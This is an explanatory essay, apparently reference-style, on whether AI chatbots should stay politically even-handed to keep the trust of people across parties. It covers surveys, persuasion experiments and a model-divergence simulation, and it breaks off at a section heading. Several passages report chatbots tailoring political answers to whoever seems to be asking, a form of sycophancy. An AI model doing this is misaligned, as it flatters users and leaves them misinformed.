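# Cross-partisan trust as a reason to keep AI even-handed when it cannot be neutral

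## What is the argument from trust, and what is it a reply to?

The argument from trust is a defence of political even-handedness in AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It is a reply to critics, who often say that no chatbot can be neutral about politics and that companies that advertise neutrality are disguising their own politics. People who make the argument concede much of this, but they hold that developers should still make their chatbots treat opposing political views with equal depth, care and willingness to help. Their reason is that a divided society needs some sources that people on every side are willing to rely on.

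Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and compose answers to users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on political use of Claude, the company's chatbot, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. People rarely asked whom or what to vote for (about 0.01%) and more often asked where a candidate stood on an issue. So if a chatbot tilts anyone's politics, it probably does so mostly through explanations and summaries, where a tilt is harder to spot than in an endorsement.

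### What even-handedness involves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This means Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should give several perspectives where neither the evidence nor moral opinion is settled. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should usually provide it, in terms the position's supporters would recognise. Anthropic also requires factual accuracy on every topic, so even-handedness does not permit a chatbot to take a middle position between a true claim and a false one.

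In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes an informal experiment. He asked a small language model from Meta whether the current war in Gaza was a genocide, and repeated the question until he had three different answers. One was that the war was not a fundamental example of genocide, and another was that the evidence suggested it might be one. Both began with a promise of objective analysis. The third gave arguments for and against using the word. Stray thinks this is probably the right default, but adds that only a survey of people on both sides could show whether each side finds its view fairly represented.

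Even-handedness also applies when a user wants something narrower than an overview of the debate. If one user asks for the strongest case that the war is a genocide and another asks for the strongest case that it is not, both should get equally good essays. A user's politics also should not change the substance of an answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with questions about the US border. One imagined user asks ChatGPT why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and another complains that the country "is being invaded". ChatGPT may match either user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same.

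None of this requires a chatbot to leave people's opinions unchanged. Stray considers and rejects training a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote. Such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change somebody's mind.

### Why critics say neutrality is impossible

The two-sided answer about Gaza also shows what critics of neutrality have in mind. Its conclusion described the genocide label as "not a standard or universally accepted term in international law". This is wrong, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 defines the term. The error also favors one side, since it gives readers a reason to discount one of the two lists of arguments they have just weighed.

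A better model would not make that mistake, but there would still be choices that accuracy alone cannot settle, each reflecting some view of what matters. The developer, or the training process, has to determine whether the chatbot presents the question as open, whether it writes "war" or "assault", whose lawyers and whose casualty figures it cites first, and which positions deserve a paragraph. Stray lists further ways to mislead people with only true statements, such as leaving out key facts and casting doubt on the credibility of particular sources.

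Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic statement of the objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, although they want to preserve something of neutrality. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can achieve it. The ideal itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. Silence is not neutral either, because declining to act leaves the stronger side with its advantage. And nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. They also give technical reasons. The texts a model learns from may be slanted, as may the human ratings developers use to refine it. Because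 a model's output varies by chance, even a model that was neutral on average could lean one way in a particular answer.

These reasons differ in strength. The point about consequences and intentions shows that neutrality would be hard to verify, not that it is impossible. The point about moderate views is an argument against centrism, but a chatbot can describe left, right and centre without recommending the centre. The point about values is harder to answer. A chatbot that gives each side a fair hearing has taken a position against people who think the other side deserves no hearing, and its developer has to decide which sides to include.

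Deciding which views to include often depends on what counts as "reasonable". Fisher and colleagues define "reasonable pluralism", a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls, as presenting all reasonable viewpoints in an answer. They note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A developer can't, because a chatbot must either mention a view or leave it out. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. Another developer might include positions according to the evidence for them, and the two rules would lead to different answers on vaccines, for example.

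Some critics go further and call neutrality itself partisan. They argue that if inaction favours the stronger side, treating a powerful group and a weak one evenly helps the powerful group. Fisher and colleagues cite versions of this complaint about racism in the United States and about wars between unequal states. They also warn of "both-sidesism", in which a chatbot makes a weak case seem more credible than it is by presenting it beside a strong one. The available information may be of lower quality on one political side, in which case equal treatment may require a developer to include worse material.

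Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They borrow a remark from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". (Raz opposed the doctrine that governments must be neutral about how people should live.) If neutrality comes in degrees, the impossibility of perfect neutrality is no reason to stop caring how far a system falls short of it.

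They then describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer. A chatbot can refuse, sidestep the question with related information, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. Three more concern a system's behaviour as a whole. It can treat all users alike or reflect each user's politics, and its developer can publish an account of its biases. The last depends on the whole market, where many systems with different leanings might balance one another, much as rival newspapers do. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusal, for example, is clear and safe, but it frustrates users and may keep information they need from them. A system that mirrors its users serves their wishes but may entrench their prejudices.

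It is hard to say how close a system is to neutral if, as Fisher and colleagues argue, the political spectrum has no neutral point to measure from. But a developer can still compare how the system treats the two sides. In an example from Anthropic, a chatbot writes three detailed paragraphs defending one position and only a few bullet points for its opposite. That chatbot is less even-handed than one that writes three paragraphs for each, whatever perfect neutrality would be. A developer can also let people on each side judge the answer, as Stray proposes. Both approaches set a more modest standard than neutrality. They assess how a system behaves toward opposing views, so a developer can pursue even-handedness without claiming to have no standpoint.

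### The reply in four premises

That neutrality comes in degrees shows that a developer could aim for less slant. It does not show why a developer should bother, when frank partisanship is also possible and arguably more honest. The argument from trust supplies a reason. It has four premises:

1. People of all parties consult the same few AI systems.
2. Important goods depend on all sides trusting those systems.
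3. Even-handedness, though it falls short of neutrality, earns more of that trust than the alternatives do.
4. Those goods outweigh the harm of the residual slant, which is the slant that remains after a developer has tried to be even-handed.

If all four premises are true, developers of widely used AI systems have good reason to keep those systems even-handed. The premises are compatible with the objection that neutrality is impossible, because they concern how people respond to a system and what follows from those responses.

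Premise 1 is a claim about the market, and it could stop being true if conservatives and liberals each came to use their own chatbot, as they have with some cable news channels. There would then be no shared source to protect, although a defender might argue for building one. Anthropic's figures show that Americans bring political matters to one of the large chatbots, but not which parties those Americans belong to. Premise 2 needs an account of what the goods are, such as a shared set of facts from which opponents can argue.

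Premise 3 is comparative, so its truth depends on the alternatives, and Fisher and colleagues' paper lists several. A chatbot could refuse all political questions, or it could openly take a side. The hardest alternative for the premise to beat is a chatbot that mirrors each user, because Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. Such a chatbot might win everyone's trust, but it would do so by telling different people different things, and two neighbours who disagreed about immigration could not settle a point by consulting it. The argument requires cross-partisan trust, the willingness of people on opposing sides to rely on the same source, and that is of little use if the source changes its account to suit the reader.

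Some direct evidence supports the premise that people trust a model more when they perceive less slant in it. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they also showed that a small change in the instructions could move many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Hall concludes that companies could measure what users perceive and adjust their models accordingly, making them "more broadly trusted". The research does not establish whether the users' perceptions were accurate.

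Premise 4 requires weighing goods against harms, and this creates a tension in the argument, because the more widely people trust a system, the more people any remaining slant will influence. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several language models. The conversations made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, which Stray notes is more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that November. The researchers had told the models to include their own subjective thoughts, so the result does not measure the slant that remains in a chatbot after its developer has tried to remove it. It does suggest that even a small slant could matter a good deal in a system everybody trusted, and a defender of the argument has to count that among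 the harms of winning broad trust.

Opponents have another reply, the complaint charge. If a developer needs every side's trust, the side that complains most about bias can demand concessions in return for its trust, and a developer who keeps making them will drift toward that side. This worry is topical. The business magazine Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's November post about political bias in the context of President Trump's order on ideology in government AI and accusations of liberal bias from his AI adviser, David Sacks. It also noted that the company had trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024.

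### Who makes the argument

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), a team at the University of California, Berkeley, give the clearest version of the argument in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They draw on the theory and practice of conflict mediation to argue that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides. A mediator who favours one party may worsen the conflict and leave both parties without a process they can regard as fair. By analogy, Stray and colleagues prefer a single AI source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources, each with its own hostile camp of believers.

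Stray and colleagues limit the claim in two ways. First, they do not ask every system to be neutral, and they see good arguments for AI designed for advocacy and activism. They call the existence of "a number of AI models which are widely used and broadly trusted" an essential public good. The argument therefore applies to general-purpose assistants and gives little reason to object to a chatbot that a political party builds for its own canvassers. Second, they grant that mediators do not always need to be neutral, since an "insider-partial" mediator, someone with close ties to the conflict, is sometimes effective. They leave open the possibility that an AI system could be openly aligned with one view and still be broadly trusted. Such a system would cast doubt on premise 3.

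Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one that opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level at which equal approval is possible. Neutral answers therefore get balanced approval by definition. The empirical questions are how high that shared approval is, which Stray and colleagues tested in a large survey of Americans, and whether people who approve of an answer also come to trust the system that wrote it.

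AI companies give the same reason in less academic terms. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic intends for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want the chatbot by default to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". They compare Claude's reticence about its political opinions to that of most professionals who deal with the public. Businesses that build products on Claude may change these defaults within limits, so Anthropic's policy, like the Berkeley team's claim, leaves room for partisan tools.

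The word "rightly" matters in that sentence because a chatbot might be seen as fair for its measured tone and tidy pairs of bullet points, whatever it left out. Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith write that people's trust in AI should respond to whether the trust is warranted, just as a reader relies on an encyclopedia because there is good reason to expect it to be accurate. Warranted trust in this sense depends on how reliable and fair the source is. They also say that their general approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and that where full neutrality is unavailable or undesirable, they aim for value judgments that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. This is close to the argument from trust, which also combines a concession about neutrality with an appeal to broad acceptance.

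OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". That point applies to each user separately, and a partisan could place the same trust in a partisan chatbot. It becomes an argument about cross-partisan trust only when we add that people of every party use the same product. Objectivity is also a stronger standard than the argument needs. Stray thinks the idea is too incoherent to serve as a standard for answers on controversial topics, because nobody can present the facts without some view about which facts are important.

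### Reasons that do not depend on trust

The argument from trust is an instrumental justification because it defends even-handedness by its good effects. Other defences are intrinsic and present even-handedness as right in itself. Anthropic's November 2025 post contains both kinds. It opens with the wish that people across the political spectrum should see Claude as fair and trustworthy. But Anthropic then explains that even-handedness matters because a model that argues more persuasively for one side, or refuses to engage with some arguments, fails both to respect users' independence and to help them form their own judgments. This second reason is intrinsic, since the model would be failing users even if none of them noticed.

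Stray, too, has an intrinsic reason alongside his instrumental one. He writes that the fairness of giving each side's views an equal say comes from "the equal dignity of the people who hold them", not from the views being equally good. Fisher and colleagues include individual autonomy and equal respect for viewpoints among the moral reasons for wanting neutrality, and add that it is difficult to know which viewpoint is best. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 announcement of a new version of the company's public rules for its models, includes human agency among the stated aims.

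A defence can also be instrumental without relying on trust. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) suggests that models which answer election questions accurately and impartially can be a positive force for the democratic process. That benefit could come from better-informed voters, whether or not supporters of the two parties trust the same chatbot.

These reasons usually support the same conduct, but Gaza may be an exception. Stray suggests that on so bitter a question, only 20% of each side might approve of even the best available answer. He is thinking of the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against them. If he is right, an even-handed chatbot earns little trust from anyone on this question, and the argument from trust gives its developer little reason to stay even-handed, though respect for the user's independence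 remains as strong a reason as before.

The appeal to respect is more vulnerable than the appeal to trust to the claim that neutrality is impossible. Anthropic objects to models that "unfairly advantage certain views", but critics of neutrality dispute what counts as unfair. Someone who appeals to trust can set that dispute aside for a while and ask people on each side what they are willing to rely on. This helps explain why the argument appeals to people who already concede that no chatbot is neutral. But the dispute returns when a developer has to show that the trust is warranted, because that requires a standard of fairness beyond people's perception that the chatbot is fair.

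## What is lost if one side stops trusting a shared AI?

According to Premise 2 of the argument from trust, important goods depend on all sides trusting the same AI systems. If one party's supporters stopped trusting a chatbot, they could keep using it but discount its answers, or leave for a system that suited their side. Discounting its answers would mainly hurt them, since they would miss useful corrections. Leaving may hurt everyone, because opponents would then have no source they could consult together.

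### Discounting a distrusted chatbot

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Leiden University political scientists DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether accusing ChatGPT of bias makes it less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

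Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group saw only a waiting screen. Another group read a general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Republicans read about its left-leaning news and academic sources, and Democrats read about its right-leaning cable news and posts on X. The last group read the same message, plus true details about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Democrats in this group also saw a photograph of Altman with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

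In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.86 points among people who had read the strongest message, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%). The message about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%, so the material about Altman added little. In the control group, 34.4% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the strongest message. The general warning had no measurable effect.

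The strongest message also lowered people's trust in AI chatbots as sources of reliable information by 0.1 standard deviations and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.2 standard deviations. These effects are small, but they came from a few paragraphs of text.

ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the accusation alone produced these differences. The transcripts suggest that it did so by making participants more argumentative. Those who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more than the control group, so they had not lost interest in the conversation. The effect was similar for both parties, although the researchers had told them opposite things about the same model. A model cannot lean both left and right overall, so at least one party was discounting ChatGPT for a lean it did not have. This supports premise 2 because it shows that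 something is lost when people distrust a chatbot. But it is a problem for premise 3, because a developer could make a chatbot perfectly even-handed and still lose people's trust to a persuasive accusation.

The experiment used only one model and one short conversation, and a chatbot told to change people's minds may provoke more resistance than one that answers a question. Most of the persuasive effect also remained despite the accusation.

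Other evidence suggests that people discount even an openly partisan chatbot less than one might expect. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news outlets and answered from a left-leaning standpoint, and the other did the same on the right. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four headlines with each chatbot, and rated them again. Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 on average when a chatbot correctly called it false. In most cases, it made little difference whether participants thought the chatbot shared their politics.

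The exception was true headlines that conflicted with a participant's politics. A chatbot the participant saw as politically distant raised trust in these headlines less than one that seemed closer to the middle. The difference was modest and did not appear for false headlines. Still, it is some of the better evidence for premise 2, because people are most tempted to dismiss a report when it is unwelcome, and a source from the other side gives them an excuse.

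Whether a loss of persuasive power is harmful depends on what the system would have persuaded people to believe. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT argued for positions with strong support among economists, so resistance meant fewer corrections. If a chatbot were nudging voters toward one candidate, resistance would be welcome. Resistance would also have helped some people in He and colleagues' experiment. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it.

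A critic of the argument from trust could therefore say that a public that half believes its chatbots is safer than one that believes them fully. That would be right if people doubted chatbots when they were wrong and believed them when they were right. An accusation of partisan bias does little to make people doubt this selectively, since it gives them a reason to resist everything the system tells them about politics, true or false. The general warning in the Leiden experiment, which advised people to treat AI as a helpful tool and not as the last word on contested issues, was closer to encouraging the kind of doubt the critic wants, but it had no effect.

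### Do partisans use different chatbots?

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in which 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, said they used one. Far more adults used ChatGPT (44%) than any other chatbot. Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* puts Gemini at 24%, Grok at 8% and Claude at 6%.

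These figures limit how much the parties can differ in which chatbots they use, though they don't break down each brand's users by party. If 49% of adults use some chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, only about 5% of adults use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republican chatbot users make up about 22% of adults. So even if everyone in that 5% were a Republican, roughly three-quarters of Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. Premise 1, that people of all parties consult the same few systems, therefore holds for now, at least for general use.

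Politics matters more when people want a chatbot to settle a political question. *@Grok Is This True?* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 1.67 million fact-check requests made between February and September 2025 on X, where users can publicly ask a chatbot to judge someone else's post. Users who asked Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity, an AI search engine. When both systems judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called the claim true and the other false.

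This is close to the use described in the argument from trust, in which opponents refer a disputed fact to a source they both accept. It already works less well for Grok than for Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Rand and his colleagues found that the systems' fact-checks moved people's beliefs toward accuracy about as much as professional fact-checkers' work does. But when participants knew which system had produced a fact-check, their responses to Grok divided by party, while their responses to Perplexity did not.

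People also tend to choose a chatbot that matches their politics when the choice is openly political. In their second experiment, He and colleagues showed 293 participants examples of the outlets each of two chatbots would search, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and let them pick one. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The chatbots' leanings were labeled unusually plainly, so these shares are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary choice between brands.

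Some companies sell chatbots to one side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question, and Pew's political quiz placed it in the most right-wing category. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot declined or gave both 50. Arya also worked poorly. Its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes scrambled the words of its reply. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its quiz answers put it on the left.

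Grok scored further right on one quiz than in earlier tests, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Andrew Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, that Americans who rated chatbots' answers in summer 2025 judged Grok's the most left-slanted. Republicans on X still preferred Grok, perhaps because of Musk's reputation and Grok's marketing more than its answers.

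Reputation could drive Democrats away from a chatbot too. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap has since grown to 12 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" campaign among left-wing organisers, which arose partly from AI executives' political donations. Even-handed answers would not satisfy people who leave for reasons like these, so a developer that wanted to keep their trust would also have to watch its executives' politics.

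### How user feedback could drive models apart

If partisans divide themselves among chatbots, the chatbots may in turn become more partisan. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues describe how this could happen without any company intending it. People's politics would have to influence which chatbot they choose. Each company would have to refine its model on feedback from its own users, and that feedback would have to change how the model answers other questions too. Users would then have to notice the differences and choose accordingly, which would restart the cycle.

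The evidence that politics influences choice comes from a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even though a political choice could cost them money. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. Overall, 71% of participants chose a model they had preferred before.

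Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback can make identical models diverge by training pairs of them on feedback from simulated users. They used Pew surveys that record how Democrats and Republicans answered multiple-choice questions. For each of 500 training questions, a model wrote eight answers. Fifty simulated users then each marked the answer with the most support in their party as best and the one with the least as worst. In each pair, one model learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The researchers then gave both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply, with no hint about who was asking.

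The two copies of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family chose different answers to 40.9% of the new questions. The figure was 20.6% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and 12.1% for a model from the French company Mistral. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. But they repeated the procedure five times for each family, and every time the copy trained on the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies also diverged on whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training, such as foreign policy, though this effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two families. After lighter training, the Qwen and Mistral pairs differed on fewer than 4% of questions.

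The researchers then put choice and feedback together in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Every user and every model has a position on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start near the centre with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, every user picks a model, and a model is more likely to attract users whose positions are close to its own. Each model then moves from its present position *z* to a new one:

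*z*(new) = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *f* is the average feedback from the model's current users, *η* is how strongly feedback moves the model, and *λ* is the strength of the pull back toward the centre. In the main simulation *η* is 0.05 and *λ* is 0.01, so a model whose audience never changed would settle five-sixths of the way from the centre to its users' average view. If *λ* were 0.05, it would settle halfway.

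But audiences change, and this reinforces the process. A model that happens to start slightly right of centre attracts slightly more right-leaning users. Their feedback moves it further right, and left-leaning users become less likely to choose it. The models drift apart but mostly keep their original order, so small accidental differences at the start determine which becomes the conservative one.

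The divergence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models or gave every model the average feedback of all users. Pooling also reduced disagreement in a small training experiment, from 31.9% of questions when two copies each learned only from their own audience to 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. A company could pool feedback across its own users, but if most of them came from one party, it would need surveys or other companies' data to represent everyone else.

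Törnberg and colleagues do not predict that the market will split. Their simulated users choose a chatbot only by political fit and, in one version, habit, and ignore price, quality and which chatbot comes with their phone. The main simulation also sets users' sensitivity to politics at about the highest level the companion experiment could plausibly support. When users were less sensitive, the models sometimes moved closer together. The 90% audiences are a deliberate exaggeration, and according to Pew's figures, ChatGPT has nothing like them at present. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would notice the differences that feedback produced in the trained copies. It is also hard to know how closely the training resembles commercial practice, because companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

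A single shared system can divide its users too. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. The Mistral model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, although the Qwen model hardly distinguished between them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that existing models already adapt their political answers to whoever seems to be asking. If so, a popular chatbot may be less of a shared source than it appears, because its users may get different answers to the same political question.

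### The case for many partisan AIs

Hall sees an attraction in a market divided among chatbots with different politics. People could choose among them, each chatbot would matter less, and no company would seem to be "dictating values to everyone", as he told Stanford Graduate School of Business. He also warns against letting experts impose a single view of what counts as evidence. If the whole country relied on one AI, the wrong owner would be dangerous, because he could change the answers everyone received. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 Musk objected to Grok's statement that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. The next day he released a version that named low fertility instead.

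Shared errors are a related danger. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes a test of several chatbots on voting in the US elections, in which about 12% of the answers could have misled people in ways that affected their ability to vote. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late. If every voter relied on one source, a mistake like that would reach all of them, and they would have no conflicting answer to make them doubt it.

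A second AI system could help people notice errors. Suppose two systems each get one question in ten wrong, and their errors are independent. If everyone uses the same system, everyone is wrong on the same 10% of questions. If half the public uses each, the average person is still wrong 10% of the time, but both halves are wrong together on only 1% of questions. On another 18%, only one half is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to check.

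Partisan systems would probably provide less of this benefit than the calculation suggests. Each would tend to err in its own side's favour, and when the two disagreed, each side would be inclined to blame the other's chatbot. People who choose a chatbot for its politics may also get less accurate answers. In ISD's test, 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3.

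Some evidence suggests that openly partisan chatbots can reduce hostility between the parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. When the chatbot posed as a member of the other party but agreed with the participant, the gap between the participant's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 11%, compared with talking to an agreeable chatbot from the participant's own party. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed also helped, though less. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least a month later.

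A partisan market probably wouldn't supply these conversations. Participants found them less satisfying, and a company that sells a chatbot to conservatives has good reason to make it a conservative that agrees with them. The experiment used that kind of chatbot as its comparison condition, and the other conditions produced better results. Hall shares this worry about echo chambers, and in another essay, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he cites research suggesting that the agreeable chatbots people prefer leave them less informed. His own survey gives some reason for optimism, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher when they perceived no slant.

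The case for several partisan AIs is strongest against the idea of a single AI that everybody trusts, but people can value cross-partisan trust without holding that idea. Stray and colleagues ask only for some broadly trusted models alongside the partisan ones. A conservative could draft a speech with a partisan chatbot such as Arya and still check a statistic with one that her liberal neighbour also trusts. If rival companies built several broadly trusted models, disagreements between them would expose errors without setting one party's source against the other's.

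This reply makes premise 2 easier to defend, since the loss becomes serious only if no broadly trusted system is left. But Törnberg and colleagues' simulation suggests that such a system could be hard to maintain. If Republicans began to leave an even-handed chatbot, its remaining users would lean Democratic. If the company kept adjusting the chatbot to its users' feedback, it would move the chatbot left and give the remaining Republicans a better reason to leave.

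## Can people who disagree approve of the same AI answer?

Premise 3 of the argument from trust is that even-handedness earns more cross-partisan trust than the alternatives do. This can be true only if people who disagree about an issue can approve of the same answer to a question about it. One reason to doubt that they can is the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed partisans to see even balanced coverage as biased against them.

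### The hostile media effect

The classic demonstration is Vallone, Ross and Lepper's *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there. Within weeks, the three Stanford psychologists recruited 144 students, some from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as mixed or neutral. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it.

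The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel), where 5 meant fair and impartial. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. The groups also disagreed about what they had seen. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group also expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

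Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data suggest that both are partly right. Partisans may perceive or remember a report's contents differently. They may also think the facts overwhelmingly favour their side, and so find a report unfair if it makes the dispute look close, even when they agree with everyone else about what it contained. The second explanation is the bigger problem for an even-handed chatbot, because better writing won't satisfy a user who objects to balance itself.

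The experiment does not establish that the coverage was fair. Neutral students gave it 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating, although the better-informed neutrals fell about midway between the two partisan groups. The same researchers had earlier found no general tendency to see hostile bias when they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles after the 1980 presidential election. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election. The researchers turned to the Middle East because they wanted partisans with stronger feelings.

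Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. In 2015, Richard Perloff reviewed the first thirty years of research and counted scores of experiments and surveys that had extended the finding to other subjects. *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies in which opposing groups rated the same material. On average, the groups' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), so the typical member of one group sees more hostility in a report than about three-quarters of the other group do. An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies had found a correlation of about 0.30, but Krismer criticises it for its statistics and for mixing different kinds of study.

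Krismer also distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the absolute form, opposing sides see neutral material as biased in opposite directions. In the relative form, both sides agree on which way slanted material leans, but the side it leans against thinks it is more slanted than the other side does.

Neither form rules out an answer that both sides approve of. The studies measured how biased people thought a report was, but two people who disagree about whether an answer leans slightly left can still both find it good enough to use. Finding out whether they do would take a different kind of survey.

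### Defining the best shared answer

Stray and colleagues' PARETO survey measured approval directly. It is based on their definition of a neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval.

Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue and a user asks a chatbot a question *x* about it. For each possible answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) be one group's average approval and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) the other's. Some answers are wasteful, because a different answer would please one group more without pleasing the other any less. If we discard all of these, the answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). (The term comes from economics, where it describes options from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.) The answer with maximum equal approval, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier for which the two groups' scores are closest:

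*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*)

Here "arg min" means the answer that makes the difference smallest. The definition considers only answers on the frontier because an answer that everybody hated would also get equal approval. It also compares the groups' approval because an answer that one side loved and the other loathed could easily be on the frontier.

In theory, exactly one answer on the frontier gets equal approval from both sides, provided that the frontier has no gaps and each side likes some answers better than the other side does. Moving along the frontier, one side's approval rises as the other's falls, so the two scores must meet and can meet only once. In practice, researchers can test only a handful of answers and pick the best of those.

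The definition doesn't refer to left and right, which makes it useful in countries where politics divides along other lines. It also ignores which side is correct and which is more powerful. Stray and colleagues reply to objections on both points, but their replies are about whether equal approval is worth having, while the survey is about whether a chatbot can get it.

### The PARETO study

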